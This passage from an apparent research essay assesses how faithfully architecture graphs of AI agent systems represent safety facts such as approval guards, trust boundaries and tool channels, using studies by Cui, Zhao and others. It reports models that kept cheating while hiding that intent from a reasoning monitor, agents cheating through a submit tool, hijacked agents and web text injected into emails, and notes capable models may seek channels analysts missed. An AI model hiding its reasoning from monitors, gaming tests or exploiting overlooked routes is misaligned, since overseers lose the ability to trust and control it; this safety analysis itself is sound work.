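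Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models continued to cheat but no longer wrote down that they intended to. A company that uses reasoning nodes to decide which behaviour to reward could therefore make those nodes less informative. If agents exchange numerical representations instead of text, there may be no readable message to store.

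A reasoning node is therefore better evidence that an agent is unsafe than that it is safe. An analyst should probably believe an agent that writes that it is about to cheat. But if the agent writes nothing suspicious, it may be honest, or the text may leave out what drove its choice.

### What a graph can guarantee for any model

Defenders of architecture graphs have a strong reply to the argument from disposition, which is that an analyst may not need to predict what the model will do. Let B(G, m) be everything that a system with graph G and model m might do, and let A(G) be everything that G allows. If G is sound, then

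B(G, m) ⊆ A(G) for every model m.

If nothing in A(G) is harmful, the system is safe whatever the model is disposed to do. The approval check in the original LangGraph build works this way, so it still holds if the vendor changes the model or the model behaves well only during tests. Behavioural testing cannot give the same assurance. Reachable authority is useful for the same reason, since it limits the damage a badly behaved model could do.

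The guarantee depends on the graph containing every channel. OpenAI's package store shows how easily an analyst can miss one, and an unrestricted shell adds more channels than anyone could list. A capable model is also likely to search for the routes the analyst overlooked, so an omission may matter much more for a strong model than for a weak one.

The guarantee can also be too broad to help, because a useful agent needs permissions that it could misuse. The email system has to let the sender write persuasive text, so A(G) includes a misleading email that the person approves. In Vaid's experiments, a legitimate program and a cheat go through the same `submit` tool to the same record, so removing that edge to stop the cheating would also block legitimate work.

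Developers can sometimes restrict what the graph allows. Vaid suggests that a system should label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agent can't see and so can't easily target. A graph could show an analyst that the hidden tests come before acceptance, but not whether an agent that fails them will report a faulty test or look for another way to pass.

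## How can the loss from a schema be measured?

Two kinds of error can make a common graph misleading in a safety review. An extractor error occurs when the extractor misses or gets wrong a fact that the schema can represent, such as a call to `send_email` that never becomes an edge. A schema error occurs when the schema has no place for a fact, such as whether code or a model reads the person's answer. A better extractor removes extractor errors, but only a change to the schema removes schema errors.

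Most published accuracy figures measure only extractor errors. Researchers typically draw the correct graph of a program by hand and count the nodes and edges that the extractor missed or wrongly added. But the hand-drawn graph uses the same schema as the extractor, so an extractor can score 100% on both LangGraph versions of the approval step even if it produces the same graph for both.

*Agentproof*'s perfect score on its 27 test cases is a result of this kind. So are the checks by Wang and colleagues, who looked for mistakes in AgentFlow's inventories "under our Agent BOM schema". *SearchAtlas* (2026), which graphs how agents search for evidence, compares the output of four extractors with human-checked graphs. The extractors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, range from 0.81 to 0.86. All four use the same schema and differ only in the model that builds the graph. Such scores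 help with choosing an extractor, but extractors could score equally well using a schema with no place for safeguards.

### Three tools that run the same command

Cui comes closer to measuring schema error by comparing three descriptions of the same code. The motivating example has three tools that each run a command on the computer:

| Tool | Where the command comes from | Check before it runs |
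|---|---|---|
| A | the agent's input | none |
| B | a constant, which overwrites the agent's input | none |
| C | the agent's input | a list of permitted commands |

A list of sensitive operations would have the same entry for all three. But a hijacked agent could run any command through A, while it could not influence the command in B. With C, it would have to find a harmful command that the allowlist permits, or a flaw in the check.

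Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, builds a small graph around each sensitive operation o and summarises its security context as

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩.

For `send_email` in the running example, the seven elements might be:

| Element | Question | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| R | Can an agent use the operation? | yes, it is the sender's tool |
| S | Where do its inputs come from? | the notes, and through them the web |
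| D | Does a dependency lead from that source to the operation? | yes |
| T | Does the data cross a trust boundary? | yes |
| P | What privileges does the operation have? | those of the company's mail account |
| G | Is there a possible guard? | the approval step |
| E | What kind of outside effect does it have? | a message leaves the company |

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source repositories with 37,542 source files, which took 51 minutes on a laptop. It found 23,866 sensitive operations. For 41% of them, it found evidence that an agent-facing input could influence the operation, and for 13% it found a possible guard. It found such evidence of influence for 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to external tools. Of the 164 operations that send messages or email, 43% had such evidence and 20% had a possible guard.

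The extractor found no privileges for any of the 23,866 operations. This is a clear case of extractor error, because the schema has a place for privileges. If one program ran a command as an administrator and another ran it from a restricted account, element P would be empty for both. The figure for guards is also hard to interpret, because an operation with no guard in its graph may be unguarded or may have a guard that the extractor didn't recognise.

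### Nine cases and five facts

To measure how much each description keeps, Cui took nine operations from two repositories that were not used to develop the tool. The reference for each case consists of five facts: the operation, its outside effect, the dependency that leads to it, the trust boundary that the data crosses, and whether there is a guard. Cui confirmed the behaviour in five cases by replacing the dangerous call with a harmless stand-in and running the code, and relied on evidence from the source code for the other four.

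| Description | Facts kept | Guards shown |
|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive operations | 9 of 45 (20%) | 0 of 5 |
| Simplified dependency graph | 18 of 45 (40%) | 0 of 5 |
| Full AgentSecGraph graph | 41 of 45 (91.1%) | 5 of 5 |

The two lower scores follow from how Cui defined the descriptions, so no experiment was needed to find them. The list keeps only the operation, so it always gets one fact out of five. The simplified graph adds the outside effect, so it always gets two, or 40%. That 40% isn't a score for AgentFlow, whose graphs include data flow and approval policies.

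The 91.1% is more informative, but it depends on which facts are in the reference. Cui chose categories that the full graph was designed to hold, and they don't include privileges, which are in the tuple. If the reference had included one fact about privileges for each case, the full graph would presumably have kept 41 of 54 facts, or 76%. Adding facts about merge rules or the choice of model could lower the score further.

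The sample is also very small. Even if the five guards were independent cases, finding all five would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 55%, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The guards come from only two repositories, so the real uncertainty is larger.

For all four facts that the full graph lost, the reference records that Cui had looked for a guard and confirmed there was none. The graph can express this only by having no guard node, but the node is also missing when the extractor overlooks a guard. An explicit value for "searched and found none" would let an analyst tell a confirmed absence from a gap in the analysis.

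A graph can keep most of these facts and still fail to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 repositories, which would be a natural set for testing this, but only one was a confirmed vulnerability. Another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. One confirmed unsafe case is too few to estimate how often a safe and an unsafe operation would get the same graph.

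### Does more detail predict failure?

Another way to value part of a schema is to leave it out and see whether predictions get worse. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, does this for dependencies in the records of agent runs. A GRADE graph has execution edges, which show the order of steps, and dependency edges, which show what each step relied on. Every dependency edge has one of three grades:

- **Observed:** the ordinary trace shows the access, for example when two steps use the same named file.
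- **Declared:** the trace omits the access, but extra logging records it. These edges still come from a run, unlike the declared edges that an extractor finds in code or configuration.
- **Inferred:** nothing records the access, so the analyst relies on an assumption. The weakest assumption is "full history", under which each step relied on every earlier step.

In the email system, the edge from `write_notes` to `read_notes` would be observed if the trace names the store. The edge from a particular note to the recipient's address would probably be inferred, because it passes through the model. Even an observed edge shows only that two steps used the same thing, not that the later step relied on what the earlier one did.

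Zhao tested the idea on 3,114 runs from six collections of tool-use, coding and web tasks. All the dependency edges were observed, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing grades in one graph helps. Zhao first used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a run failed from its size, measured by the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four features of the dependency graph, including edges per step and the relative length of the longest chain.

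To test whether the predictions carry over to unfamiliar data, Zhao trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance:

| Collection left out | Run size | Run size and observed dependencies | Run size and full-history dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.436 | 0.553 | 0.443 |
| SWE-agent | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.605 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.359 | 0.590 | 0.342 |
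| OpenHands | 0.699 | 0.696 | 0.699 |
| tau2-bench | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.723 |
| Web tasks | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.287 |

The model beat chance on all six collections when it used observed dependencies, but did worse than chance on two when it used run size alone. This is the best result for the dependency graph, but it's fragile. Adding dependencies lowered the score on three collections. When Zhao replaced the simple model with one that can fit curves, using run size and dependencies together gave scores below chance on three.

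Zhao also checked whether it mattered which steps the edges connected, by rewiring each graph so that every step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. Within a single collection, the rewired graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones, doing better by an average of 0.0003. When predicting for a collection left out of the training data, the real graphs had their largest lead on SWE-Gym, but this lead reversed when Zhao also removed the other coding collections from the training data. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the exact connections improved the predictions.

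A graph with hundreds of edges can look detailed and score well while containing no information except the length of the run. The full-history graph of a run with n steps always has n(n − 1)/2 edges, so every run with 29 steps has the same 406 edges, whatever the agent did. Yet in tests within SWE-Gym, adding these edges gave a higher score than adding the observed ones (0.828 against 0.804).

Failure prediction doesn't test faithfulness directly. Most of the failures here are unfinished or incorrect tasks rather than harmful acts, and an AUROC averages over many runs rather than describing every pair of systems. But Zhao's control would be useful for safety analysis too. If an analyser does equally well after someone scrambles part of the graph, that part probably isn't contributing to the result.

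### A direct test with pairs of systems

The definition of faithful suggests a more direct test. One pair of systems with the same graph and different answers is enough to make a schema unfaithful, so a tester can deliberately build pairs that might be of this kind. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Choose a schema and a safety outcome, such as an email going out without approval.
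2. Build a system, and then a copy with one feature changed so that the outcome is possible in only one of the two.
3. Confirm this without using the graph, by reading the code or by running both systems with a stand-in for the email tool.
4. Draw both graphs by hand, and also run the extractor on both systems. Ignore differences that are only in names.
5. Count the pairs in which both systems get the same graph.

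The email system could supply pairs like these. The last column gives the expected result for the small schema from the running example, with its four node kinds and two edge kinds:

| Feature | Safe version | Unsafe version | Outcome that differs | Same hand-drawn graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rule | the notes keep a fraud warning from one of two readers | the other reader's entry overwrites the warning | an email goes to a known fraudster | yes |
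| Enforced approval | code checks the person's answer | a model interprets the answer | an unapproved email goes out | yes |
| Runtime tools | the host admits only tools on a fixed list | the host admits any tool that a server adds | the reader emails the notes to a stranger | yes |
| Shared store | reader and sender use separate files | they use the same file | text from the web gets into an email | no |
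| Model | the sender's model keeps to the facts | the sender's model exaggerates | a customer receives a false claim | yes |

Larger schemas would do better. The one by Chen and colleagues includes merge rules, and AgentFlow's has a node for the model. The shared store illustrates the difference between the two errors. An analyst who reads the code would draw two stores for the safe version and one for the unsafe version, so the schema can represent the difference. AgentFlow could still produce the same graph for both versions if ordinary tool functions open the files, which would be an extractor error.

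Suppose that the two systems have the same hand-drawn graph in 10 of 50 pairs and the same extracted graph in 18. The schema then loses the difference between the systems in 20% of the pairs, and the schema and extractor together lose it in 36%. Any method that uses only the extracted graphs can therefore be right about at most 82 of the 100 systems.

The tester also needs pairs that differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of two unrelated functions. Otherwise, a schema could get a perfect score by storing a fingerprint of the source code, which separates every pair but doesn't help identify which system is safe. A schema that also separates most of the harmless pairs may be separating the other pairs for irrelevant reasons.

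### Where the pairs could come from

Software testers use a similar method called mutation testing, in which they introduce one small fault at a time and check whether their tests detect it. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this to agents by changing exactly one of four components: the prompt, the tools, the model or the context.

The closest precedent for the paired test is by Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. They ran ten workflows and 1,084 altered copies, using GPT-4.1 mini as the agents' model. Three kinds of change left the workflow's agents, tool permissions and delegations as they were:

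| Change | Altered copies | Copies with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns errors or malformed data | 80 | 62 |
| Two agents swap prompts | 47 | 43 |
| An agent loses its prompt | 47 | 37 |
| Total | 174 | 142 (82%) |

So a graph of only agents, permissions and delegations would miss a change in behaviour in most of these cases. But a "different outcome" means that the agents took different steps or changed from completing the task to refusing it, which may be harmless. The study's safety measure counts only tool calls that the original workflow's list of restrictions forbids. Since the graph defines what is unsafe, this measure can't detect harm that the graph can't represent, and it registers none for these 174 copies.

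Agents also behave differently from run to run even when nothing about them has changed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduce the effect of this variation by running each test three times and taking the majority result. A paired test should also compare an unchanged system with itself to measure how often results differ by chance.

Bug reports with a fix are another source of pairs. Chen and colleagues collected 135 such pairs, but these can't reveal schema errors because every bug in them is visible in the graph. The 78 reports they excluded might be more useful, since a schema might not represent their causes, such as configuration.

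### How many pairs are enough?

One shared graph proves that a schema is unfaithful for the chosen outcome, but no number of separated pairs can prove that it is faithful. They can only limit how common shared graphs are likely to be. If a fraction p of all relevant pairs share a graph, the probability of finding none in n random pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

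p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Pairs tested, none with a shared graph | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Finding no shared graph in fifty pairs would therefore be encouraging, but the true rate of shared graphs could still be as high as about 6%. If those fifty pairs included ten for each of the five features in the email example, the rate for any single feature could be as high as 26%.

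The calculation also assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the systems the tester cares about. Fifty variations on the email program would mostly be evidence about that program. A better sample would start from real projects in several frameworks and change a feature in each.

Pairs that differ in their model take more work to test, because a model may exaggerate in one draft and not in the next. The tester has to define the outcome as a rate, such as false claims in more than 1% of drafts. By the same formula, the tester needs about 300 drafts without a false claim to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The tester would have to repeat this for every model and every kind of task.

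### Features nobody thought to vary

The test can't reveal the loss of a feature that nobody thought to change. Before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in a package store, few testers would have built a pair that differed only in whether agents could write to the store. A schema's designers are especially likely to overlook such features, because they would have included any they thought of. A separate team should therefore build the pairs, ideally before seeing the schema.

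Changing one feature at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two features change together. An agent may be safe with a shell but no network access, or with network access but no shell. With both, it might be able to send email without approval. Five features form ten pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly as testers add features.

New incidents could partly make up for this. A team could freeze its schema and, for each incident reported afterwards, compare the system's graphs before and after the repair. The share of incidents in which the two graphs are the same would estimate the loss from features the designers hadn't considered, but only for reported failures.
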